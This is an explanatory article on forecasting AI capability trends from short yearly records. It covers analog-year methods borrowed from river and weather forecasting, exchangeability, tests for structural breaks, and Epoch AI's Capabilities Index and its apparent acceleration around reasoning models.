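# Stationarity in yearly records of AI development, and forecasting from past years

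## Forecasting the next year of AI from past years

Analog-year forecasting predicts the next value in a yearly series by treating earlier years as samples of what the coming year could bring. Weather and river forecasters named the method and developed most of its theory. People who forecast AI rarely use the name, but many of them reason this way when they look at how much AI advanced in each of the last few years and expect a similar advance in the next.

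The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, provides a simple example. The frontier, or the best score any model had reached by a given date, was 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025. It therefore rose 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. A forecaster who expects 2026 to resemble one of these years can add each gain to 155.1, which gives a range of 167.5 to 171.6 for the end of 2026, with a midpoint of 169.5. Epoch's trend line, which runs through the individual frontier models released since September 2024, gives a similar figure of 169.9 for the last day of 2026.

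Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this training takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers use to score different models.

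Benchmark scores, training compute and counts of AI incidents all form yearly records. Forecasts beyond the next year often start from such records too. For a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended existing trends in compute, power and data to 2030, and from these inferred how well AI would perform in fields such as software engineering and molecular biology. Epoch also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the trends and judged that each could probably be overcome. The forecast therefore combines extrapolation with an argument for why the coming years should resemble the past ones.

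### Rivers and weather

The simplest version of the method comes from water management, where forecasters estimate how much water a river will carry over the coming months. *National weather service extended streamflow prediction* (Twedt, Schaake and Peck, 1977) described the technique while the US National Weather Service was still developing it, and *Extended Streamflow Forecasting Using NWSRFS* (Day, 1985) set out its theory and uses. Hydrologists now usually call it ensemble streamflow prediction. The forecaster starts a computer model of the river basin from today's snow, soil moisture, river and reservoir conditions, then runs it once for each year in the weather archive, as if that year's weather were about to happen again. Each run produces one possible sequence of future river flows, called a trace.

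In *Conditionally Resampling from Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts Using a k-Nearest Neighbor Bootstrapping Approach*, Middleton, Rajagopalan and Coors give the example of an archive from 1950 to 2008, which yields 59 traces, one for each year. Current practice counts each trace as equally likely, so if 12 of them rose above some flood level, the forecaster would put the chance of a flood at 12/59, or about 20%.

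Day stated that the method assumes past weather is representative of the weather that may come. Bastola, Misra and Li (2013), in *Seasonal Hydrological Forecasts for Watersheds over the Southeastern United States*, noted the same assumption as a caveat. The method has nonetheless lasted. Chan, Facer-Childs and colleagues (2026), in *UK Hydrological Outlook using Historic Weather Analogues*, tested a newer technique on 314 British catchments. The newer technique did better across the country in winter, but the improvements were modest in other seasons, and Chan and colleagues still describe the older method as "tough to beat".

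Much of its skill comes from the starting conditions rather than the old weather, as Chan and colleagues explain. Forecasts can be useful up to a year ahead in parts of southern and eastern England, where aquifers store a lot of water, but accuracy drops rapidly in the fast-draining catchments of the north and west.

A forecast of next year's AI frontier adds a gain estimated from past years to the current level, which the forecaster already knows. Including the known level can make a poor forecast look good. Suppose the frontier score is 155, the forecast for next year is 170 and the outcome is 165. The forecast is only about 3% above the final score, but the predicted gain of 15 is 50% above the actual gain of 10. The error in the gain is the one that matters for judging whether past years were a good guide.

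River forecasters have a physical model that calculates a year's flow from its weather, but AI forecasters have no comparably tested model for calculating a benchmark score from a year of research and spending. They therefore usually base their forecasts on the total gains of past years, without separating the causes of those gains.

Ensemble streamflow prediction in its basic form uses every year in the archive. Analog methods in the narrower sense use only the past cases most like the present, or give those cases more weight. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, connect the idea to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who observed that exactly the same conditions never recur, so the useful principle is "from like antecedents follow like consequents". Weather forecasters worked largely this way until the First World War, relying on their memory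 of similar weather patterns.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whom Platzer and Chapron credit with coining the term "analogue", gave the procedure a mathematical form. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at the present time t, the forecaster searches the archive for an earlier time s at which x(s) was within a small distance ε of x(t). The forecast for x(t + T) is then x(s + T), the state recorded a time T after s. Even with a good match, the two histories drift apart, and in a chaotic system the gap grows exponentially.

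Finding a good match was the harder problem. In 1969 Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily data on the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, the search covered more than 400,000 pairs of states. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this result to the atmosphere's dimension, the number of independent ways in which it can vary. Van den Dool had shown in 1994 that the archive needed grows exponentially with this number. Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two matching flow patterns over the whole Northern Hemisphere.

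Platzer and colleagues also derive how close a match to expect. With L independent past states and dimension d, the typical distance to the k-th best analog is roughly (k/L)^(1/d). Halving that distance therefore takes 2^d times as many past states, which is four times as many when d is 2 and about a thousand times as many when d is 10. For this reason, modern users of the method first reduce the description of the present to a few variables.

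Even then, the record can be too short. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) describes an attempt to predict whether El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop that winter. A search of 1950 to 2013 for years with similar sea temperatures found six. Three were followed by El Niño and three by neutral conditions. The article attributes this inconclusive result to having only about 60 years of reliable records. It adds that forecasters had largely abandoned analog systems for El Niño and similar problems because newer models were more accurate.

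The record for AI is far shorter. Epoch's current ECI data begin in 2023 and contain only two complete calendar-year gains before 2026. A forecaster looking for a past year that matches the present on just three features, such as the growth of training compute, the main training method and the level of spending, would need roughly eight times as many years of data to halve the mismatch. Reweighting the past years, or blending several into a constructed analog, does not lengthen the record. In practice, AI forecasters mostly use the last few years without selecting or reweighting them.

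### Levels, gains and stationarity

Weather analogs depend on the atmosphere repeatedly returning to roughly similar states. Cecconi and colleagues describe this with a probability that does not change with time, which is the fraction of a long enough period that the system spends in each region of its possible states. If that fraction is 1/1,000 for some region, the system returns there every 1,000 time steps on average.

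An AI frontier cannot fall, by definition, and in most records it keeps rising, so next year's level will normally be higher than any on record and no past year will match it. River forecasters face a mild version of this problem. Svensson notes in *Seasonal river flow forecasts for the United Kingdom* that when a river is at an unprecedented height, the most similar past sequences may all be too low. One version of the method therefore shifts those sequences up to the current flow before using them to forecast. The AI level is unprecedented nearly every year, so forecasting it from past years requires a shift of this kind.

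The usual solution is to work with yearly gains. If y(t) is the value of the record at the end of year t, the gain is g(t) = y(t) − y(t−1). If growth is exponential, forecasters take logarithms first. For example, a quantity that goes 1, 4, 16, 64 has raw increases of 3, 12 and 48, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. In AI, an analog-year forecast treats next year's gain as a draw from the gains of all past years, or of those the forecaster judges most similar.

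Such a forecast relies on stationarity in the gains only, meaning that the distribution producing them does not change over time. The gains themselves may still vary a good deal from year to year, as 16.5 and 12.4 do.

Whether gains look stationary depends partly on the scale. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts Todd had made in 2025 that proved too slow. They were too slow partly because Todd had not appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, and had been thinking of something more like 10% to 12%. Globaia, which republishes the ECI, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the distance between two models is meaningful. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn steady gains into rising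 ones without any change in the models.

Statisticians often use a related condition called exchangeability, under which the yearly gains could be shuffled and their dates removed without losing anything useful for the forecast. This is weaker than assuming that the years are independent draws from one known distribution. Suppose the field has an unknown underlying pace, and each year's gain varies randomly around it. A large gain in one year is then evidence of a fast pace, and so of large gains in other years, which means the years are not independent from the forecaster's point of view. But they are exchangeable, because a large gain is equally good evidence whichever year it occurs in.

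Exchangeability rules out any lasting change in the distribution of gains. It also rules out some stationary series. For example, if strong years tend to follow strong years, the long-run distribution can stay fixed while the most recent year is a better predictor of the next one than an older year is.

### What a few years can support

Exchangeability is enough to give exact probabilities for a simple kind of forecast, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Take n past gains and the coming one, n + 1 in all, and suppose that no two are equal. If the order carries no information, each of the n + 1 gains is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that next year's gain exceeds every past gain is therefore

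1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance that it falls below every past gain is also 1/(n + 1). What remains is the chance that it falls inside the range of past gains:

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Past gains | Chance of a new maximum | Chance of falling inside the past range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 80% |
| 19 | 5% | 90% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 96.7% |

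The forecast of 167.5 to 171.6 for the end of 2026 uses only two past gains, so it is a 33% interval even if the assumption holds. Four gains would give a 60% interval. A 90% interval needs 19 gains, and a series whose first gain was in 2024 will not have that many until the end of 2042. The river forecaster's 59 years of weather are more than enough for a 90% interval under the same assumption.

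These percentages describe how often such ranges succeed over many forecasts, and the probability for one particular set of numbers can differ. If four past gains lie very close together, their range is unusually narrow, and a forecaster may reasonably give it less than a 60% chance of containing the next gain. The formulas also do not show how far outside the range a miss will fall.

The chance that future gains stay within the past range falls quickly as a forecast covers more years. All of the next m gains stay within the range of the past n only if both the largest and the smallest of the n + m gains are in the past, which has probability n(n − 1)/[(n + m)(n + m − 1)]. With four past years and four future years, this probability is 12/56, or 21%, so a forecaster should expect at least one future year to fall outside the historical range even if nothing about AI development changes.

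Forecasters can state higher confidence from a short record only by adding assumptions. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for the score of a new frontier model at the end of 2026. Instead of two calendar-year gains, it uses the 13 models that set a new frontier between September 2024 and June 2026, and it assumes that they scatter around a straight line. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data, then adds the scatter of individual models. The calculation covers uncertainty about the line's position and slope, but not the possibility that the trend bends after the last observation.

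### How a record can break

A structural break is a lasting change in the level, slope or spread of a series. The breakpoint is the date of the change, and a regime is the period on either side of it during which one set of parameters describes the series. In AI records, new training methods, new disclosure rules or larger-scale deployment can cause breaks.

A new training method may change the trend in some measures of AI capability but not in others. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first public reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several possible curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate straight lines fit best, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth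 measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

Disclosure rules can alter a record while the models stay the same. If a new law obliges companies to report incidents that they used to keep private, the reported count will probably rise the following year even if the number of incidents does not. This is a recording change, which is a change in what people measure, disclose or report. A process change is a change in AI development itself. Recording changes can also alter the figures for past years. Epoch refits its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points as a result. The gains of 16.5 and 12.4 come from the data as they stood in September 2026, so a forecaster working at the end of 2025 would have seen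 somewhat different numbers.

As deployment grows, incidents have more chances to occur. If twice as many people use a system in the same way, twice as many incidents should follow, even though each use is as risky as before. Dividing the number of incidents by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, gives a rate. The unadjusted count is a valid measure of total incidents, but it can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how safe the systems are.

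A break in the record affects a forecast differently depending on whether it changes the level or the slope. A jump in the level produces one exceptional yearly gain, after which gains return to their old size. The forecaster misses that year and may then overestimate the following ones by treating the exceptional gain as typical. A change in slope alters every later gain, and an average over all past years adjusts to it very slowly. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. If a record had four years of 6-point gains followed by a lasting change to 14, the average gain would be 7.6 after one year at the new pace and still only 10 after four.

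For the first year or so, a forecaster cannot easily tell a jump from a new slope, since either one produces a single large gain. Todd describes facing this problem in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be too slow because the faster trend continued.

The slope may be changing again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI evaluation group METR that the developer Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI is contributing much more to its own development in 2026 than it did in earlier years, which is a reason to doubt that 2027 is exchangeable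 with those years.

A break can also change only the spread of yearly gains. If gains start to vary more widely around the same average, a forecast range based on earlier years will be too narrow, and gains will fall above or below it too often. A forecaster who checks only the average will not notice this.

A change in how data are recorded can produce any of these patterns. A switch to a broader definition of an incident looks like a jump, a reporting duty that companies adopt gradually looks like a steeper slope, and a switch to a smaller sample looks like a wider spread. Forecasters often cannot tell from the numbers alone whether AI development or the recording changed, so they also need to know how each year's data were collected.

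## Tests for a break in a short record

Statisticians test for a structural break by measuring how much better a model fits the record when its parameters can change at some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. Most AI records have few points, so the result depends heavily on the noise and on how the analyst chose the date.

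### A break at a known date

The econometrician Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one straight line to all n observations and adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Call this sum SSE₁. The analyst then splits the record at the date in question, fits a separate line to each part and adds the squared distances from both lines to get SSE₂. If each line has k parameters, the test statistic is

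F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂)/k] / [SSE₂/(n − 2k)].

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the remaining noise around the two lines. A straight line has an intercept and a slope, so k is 2. Either a jump in level or a change in slope can make F large.

Take eight invented half-yearly scores of 10, 14, 17, 21, 27, 36, 43 and 52, and suppose a new training method arrived after the fourth. A single line through all eight rises 5.98 points per half-year, with SSE₁ = 53.98. The line through the first four scores rises 3.6 points per half-year and misses them by a total of only 0.2 in squared distance. The line through the last four rises 8.2 points and misses by 0.8. SSE₂ is therefore 1.0, and

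F = [(53.98 − 1.0)/2] / [1.0/4] = 26.49/0.25 ≈ 106.

Among records with no break, and with independent, normally distributed errors of constant spread, F would exceed 6.94 in only 5% and reach 106 in about one in 3,000.

These invented scores lie almost exactly on their two lines, which real scores rarely do. Adding errors of 3, −2, 2, −3, 2, −4, 3 and −1 changes them to 13, 12, 19, 18, 29, 32, 46 and 51. The slope still rises, from 2.2 to 8.0, but SSE₂ is now 33.8 and F is only 5.3, below the 5% threshold. The errors average 2.5 points in size, while the record rises by about 40 points.

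The table gives the chance that the test finds the break at the 5% level if the true path follows the two original lines and each score has an independent normal error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of finding the break |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 99% |
| 2 points | 58% |
| 3 points | 30% |
| 4 points | 19% |

The slope more than doubles in this example, but with errors of 3 points the test misses the break 70% of the time. An insignificant result from a record like this is very weak evidence that the trend stayed the same.

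### Searching for the date

Chow's threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) illustrates the problem with the oil shock of 1974. Economists single out that year because output slowed after it, so a conventional test at 1974 cannot show whether the shock had an effect. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1992) made the same objection to a supposed break in the trend of US output after the Second World War. Researchers had picked the date after examining the data, and conventional p-values did not account for this. Christiano concluded that the evidence did not justify dropping the assumption of an unbroken trend.

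Richard Quandt's remedy, proposed in 1960, is to calculate the statistic at every permissible date and keep the largest value. The largest of many statistics tends to be bigger than one calculated at a fixed date, so it needs a higher threshold. Donald Andrews worked out the theory in 1993, and the method is now called the Quandt-Andrews test. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected thresholds. For two parameters, with the search limited to the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold is 11.72, compared with 5.97 for a date fixed at the midpoint. Dividing by the number of parameters converts these thresholds to F values of about 5.9 and 3.0. In a large sample, an F of 4 would be significant at a date chosen beforehand but not at a date found by searching.

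Even the threshold of 5.9 is only a rough guide for a record with a trend. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, shows that tests on records with a linear trend need their own table of thresholds. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, simulated unbroken records of 1,000 observations and tested them for a joint break in level and slope. Thresholds meant for records without a trend gave false alarms in 8.6% of these records instead of the intended 5%.

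When a record is short, tests based on large-sample theory can overstate the evidence for a break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. Hansen then simulated many sets of data without a break and counted how often they produced a statistic as large as the real one. This gave a p-value of 0.106. The two values differed this much even with about 200 observations, although the model also had seven parameters to test.

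On the eight original scores, a search over every split with at least two points on each side correctly places the break after the fourth score. On the noisy scores, it places the break after the third, where F is 5.6. The p-value for that split would be 0.07 if the analyst had fixed the date in advance. Multiplying it by five, the number of splits tried, gives a cautious upper limit of 0.34. The same correction gives 0.002 for the original scores, so that break is still clearly significant.

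The search also estimates the date of the break, but the estimate can be very imprecise. In the growth example, one standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. Hansen adds that these tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a record, the period that matters most to a forecaster. The usual search leaves out the last 15% of the observations.

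Andrews designed a separate test for a break at the end of a record. It compares the errors in the last few observations with the errors in every earlier run of the same length, and indicates a break if the latest errors are unusually large. A short record limits this test too, because with only ten earlier runs, the latest run would have the largest errors of the eleven about 9% of the time even if nothing had changed.

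### Several breaks, or a curve

A record may have more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, provided the theory for estimating and testing several breaks at unknown dates. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes three tests based on their work. An analyst can test for a specified number of breaks, for any number up to a maximum, or for whether a record with a given number of breaks has one more.

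The method chooses the set of break dates that gives the smallest total squared error. Trying every combination of dates would take too long for a long record, but a record of T observations has at most T(T + 1)/2 possible segments, so a computer can fit a line to each segment once and then find the best combination of segments.

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend testing first for any number of breaks up to a maximum, then adding breaks one at a time. Starting with a test for a single break can end the search too early. For example, if a record speeds up for a while and then returns to its old pace, a single split may hardly improve the fit. Eight scores are too few for this procedure, since fitting three separate lines uses six parameters and leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

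Many analysts choose between one line and two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs no table of thresholds. For normal errors it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + p ln(n),

where p is the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lowest value wins. An additional parameter has to reduce the first term by at least ln(n) to be worth including, which is 2.08 for eight observations. The next table applies the formula to the invented scores and includes a smooth quadratic curve as a third possibility.

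| Model | Parameters | BIC, original scores | BIC, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 19.4 | 26.1 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | −0.2 | 19.3 |
| Two lines, split after the fourth | 4 | −8.3 | 19.8 |

BIC clearly favours two lines for the original scores. For the noisy scores, two lines still have a much lower BIC than one, although the Chow test was not significant. The curve has a slightly lower BIC than two lines. Counting the break date as a fifth parameter would add 2.08 to the BIC values for two lines.

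BIC and the Chow test disagree because BIC favours a break on weak evidence when the record is short. Suppose the data follow a single line with independent normal errors, and the analyst compares that line with two lines split at a fixed date. With n observations, the probability that BIC wrongly favours two lines is n^(−(n − 4)/n). This is about 1% for 100 observations, but 17% for 13 and 35% for eight, and searching for the best date raises it. Casini and Perron report simulations in which step-by-step testing estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did. Analysts can measure the false-alarm rate of their whole procedure by running it on synthetic trends without a break, as Epoch AI did for its capabilities index.

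Smooth acceleration can look like a break even in a record with no noise. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64 follow a single curve, but a Chow test at the midpoint gives F = 40, far above the 5% threshold of 6.94. The test correctly rejects a single straight line, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that something happened after the fourth value. This mistake affects forecasts, because gains level off at a new size after a break in slope but keep growing along a curve.

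### Watching for a break as data arrive

The tests so far look back over a finished record. A forecaster who updates every few months can instead keep a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of recent forecast errors. One common version is

C(t) = max[0, C(t − 1) + e(t) − a],

where e(t) is the latest gain minus the expected gain and a is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The sum returns to zero when gains are normal and builds up when they keep exceeding expectations. A forecaster who wants to catch slowdowns as well keeps a second sum for errors in the other direction.

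In the original invented record, a forecaster might expect gains of 3.6 points after the fourth score. The next gains are 6, 9, 7 and 9, so the errors are 2.4, 5.4, 3.4 and 5.4. With an allowance of 1, the CUSUM rises to 1.4, 5.8, 8.2 and 12.6. An alarm set at 5 would go off after two half-years. Setting it lower would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

Econometricians have used a related CUSUM test for regressions since 1975. Hansen warned that it essentially detects only changes in the intercept, so it can miss a change in slope. Testing the gains avoids this problem, because a change in a record's slope is a change in its average gain.

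Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability of a recent break instead of an alarm. It assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last break. When a new value arrives, the forecaster calculates how likely that value was under each length, then updates the probabilities using these likelihoods and a preset chance of a new break.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a break assumed in advance. Suppose past yearly gains lead a forecaster to expect a gain of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3, if the old regime continues. After a break, the forecaster would expect 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8. The actual gain is 14. If the forecaster had put the chance of a break that year at 10%, it should rise to 56%, but from a starting point of 2% it should rise to only 19%. A long record would help the forecaster estimate how often breaks occur,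 but with a short one the forecaster largely has to guess.

All these methods assume that a break lasts until the next one. In 1989, the economist James Hamilton published a Markov-switching model that allows old regimes to return, as recessions do. In this model, the record moves between a small number of regimes, each with its own average gain and a fixed probability of switching in every period. The analyst can't observe the current regime directly, and so estimates the probability of each regime from the gains.

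The possibility of returning to a slow regime lowers forecasts made during a fast one. For example, gains might be 14 points a year in the fast regime and 6 in the slow one, with each regime having a 90% chance of continuing for another year. If the record is in the fast regime now, the expected gain is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 = 13.2 points for next year and 11.3 for the fifth year ahead, and it approaches 10 over the long run. If the break were permanent, the expected gain would stay at 14.

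Estimating the probabilities in a switching model requires a record with several switches in each direction. If development has sped up once and never slowed down, the record contains no returns to the old pace from which to estimate the chance of one. Even if that chance were 50% each year, two years would pass without a return a quarter of the time. A forecast from the model would then depend mostly on the forecaster's opinion about whether the old pace could come back.

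### Why AI records are hard cases

Frontier records violate the assumption of independent errors because a model enters the record only if it beats every earlier one. If the trend is 14 points a year and one model scores 5 points above it by luck, no model that is on trend can set a new frontier for about four months. Successive models from one company also tend to share data and methods, so if one is above the trend, the next is likely to be above it too.

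Doornik simulated the effect of such dependence in records of 100 observations with no break. When each error carried over half of the previous one, an uncorrected 5% test for a break in level and slope gave false alarms 56% of the time. Doornik's corrected version, which also runs the test on the gains, reduced this to 4.5%. Dependence also removes information that no correction can restore, which makes real breaks harder to detect. In records of 60 observations with one real break, the corrected test detected the break every time when errors were independent, but 41% of the time when each error carried over nine-tenths of the previous one.

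Epoch AI's current trend line is based on 13 frontier models, far fewer than that. If half of each model's error carried over to the next, the 13 would give an estimate of the average about as precise as one from five independent observations. Temporary swings can also look like breaks. *Is there a trend break in US GNP*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that at moderate sample sizes a widely used test often finds a break in the trend when there was only a temporary swing. An AI record could show such a swing if one company moved unusually far ahead and the others took a year to catch up.

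Uneven release dates make it harder to locate a break. If no model sets a new frontier between March and September, every date in that gap splits the record the same way and gives the same F statistic. Several releases in one month count as several observations, but together they add little information about the slope.

An analyst can avoid the uneven dates by numbering the records in order, but this changes what the test measures. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest running since May 2024, challenges entrants to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. A forum analysis, summarised by Google's Gemini model, applied Quandt's test to the sequence of records. It found the strongest break at record 12, when contestants adopted a faster way of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to earlier ones. Each doubling of the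 record number came with a 43% cut in training time before the break and a 31% cut after it.

The forum summary does not give the test statistic or the threshold, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is. Each record also builds on the code of earlier ones, which makes the observations dependent. Because the records came at very uneven intervals, a smaller improvement per record does not necessarily mean slower progress per month.

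Analysts of AI records also tend to know which dates look interesting before they run a test, much as economists did with 1974. One safeguard is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on dates when nothing notable happened. Rafe and Das (2026) did this in *Coupled-NeuralHP* for a model that links US publications of AI patents to Google searches for AI terms. They tested each month of 2022 as a possible break by comparing a single fit over the surrounding 24 months with separate fits to the months before and after the break. Four of the months contained milestones, such as the releases of the image generator DALL-E 2 in April and ChatGPT in November, and the other eight served as placebos.

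February, a placebo month, ranked first, and the ChatGPT month ranked 11th of 12. Rafe and Das write that no milestone was in the top three, but their table puts DALL-E 2 second. The average scores were similar, at −2.09 for milestone months and −2.26 for placebo months. Rafe and Das concluded that they had found no robust break at any milestone.

There were twice as many placebos as real events, so a placebo would come first two times in three by chance. The low rank of ChatGPT and the similar averages are therefore more informative than February's first place. One placebo also overlapped with a real event, since the 24 months around February 2022 include the release of ChatGPT. Patents are a slow measure too, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Most inventions prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared after the data ended in December 2023.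 The result is good evidence against assuming a break in these two series at a famous date, but it is little evidence about whether AI capabilities changed pace in 2022.

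## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the arrival of reasoning models

Most AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years of release, so few give a long yearly record alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues published the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and used it to look for a break in the trend. On this scale, the frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, the year the first reasoning models came out.

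### How Epoch builds the index

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. A model's score on a benchmark then depends on how far this number lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

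Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes (2 ln 4)/α index points, where α is the slope. This is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

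The benchmarks' difficulties aren't known in advance, so the index estimates them together with the models' capabilities, using models tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose two models score 40% and 60% on an old benchmark, and the second also scores 10% on a new one. The old benchmark's scores place the two models relative to each other, and the 10% score places the new benchmark's difficulty well above both models' capabilities.

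Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so it did not assume any particular trend over time.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those models are 20 points and 413 days apart, so the average pace between them is 17.7 points a year by definition. Epoch AI therefore treats only a change in pace, not the pace itself, as a sign of faster or slower progress.

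Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks.

### A break in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, with the date of the bend also estimated from the data. The best fit put the bend in April 2024 (one caption in the paper gives March). The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in these units and 20 points apart on Epoch's current scale, so the two slopes are roughly 8.4 and 16.4 points a year on the current scale. The increase was slightly less than the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

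They also tried the procedure on synthetic records in which models improved steadily until some date and then two, four or eight times as fast. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

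The procedure also detected accelerations in synthetic records with a constant pace, at a false-alarm rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. At the average rate, a forecaster who gave an acceleration a 20% chance beforehand should raise it only to about 40% after an alarm, even if the procedure never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the procedure as a prompt for further investigation.

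Ho and colleagues also ran a hindcast, extending the frontier's trend as of the start of September 2024. They deliberately chose the cutoff that would be hardest on the method, and every model that set a new frontier after it was a reasoning model. The projection slightly underestimated the capabilities of the models released over the following year.

Epoch AI repeated the search on 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The BIC score, where lower is better, was 47.0 for the bend and 50.4 for a straight line. This analysis only weakly confirms the first result, because both use Epoch's own collection of benchmark scores.

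The bend in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One likely reason for the gap is that Epoch required the two lines to meet. Connected lines cannot show a jump, so if the frontier jumped in September, the best-fitting bend will come earlier so that the second line is high enough to fit the scores after the jump.

The same 17 scores support this explanation. Two unconnected lines that switch at o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, fit the scores slightly better than Epoch's connected lines. Their total squared error is about 133, compared with 138, and both fits have four fitted parameters. Epoch's table pairs the release date of the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with the score of the September version. Replacing that entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model that summer, widens the gap to 128 for the unconnected lines and 141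 for the connected ones. The data therefore give no good reason to think progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

### Lines and curves

Progress can also speed up gradually, without a break. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight descriptions of the trend. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

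Epoch applied all eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. To test how well each curve predicted later models, Epoch fitted it to only the first four or five points, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, these forecasts began in June 2024. Epoch decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

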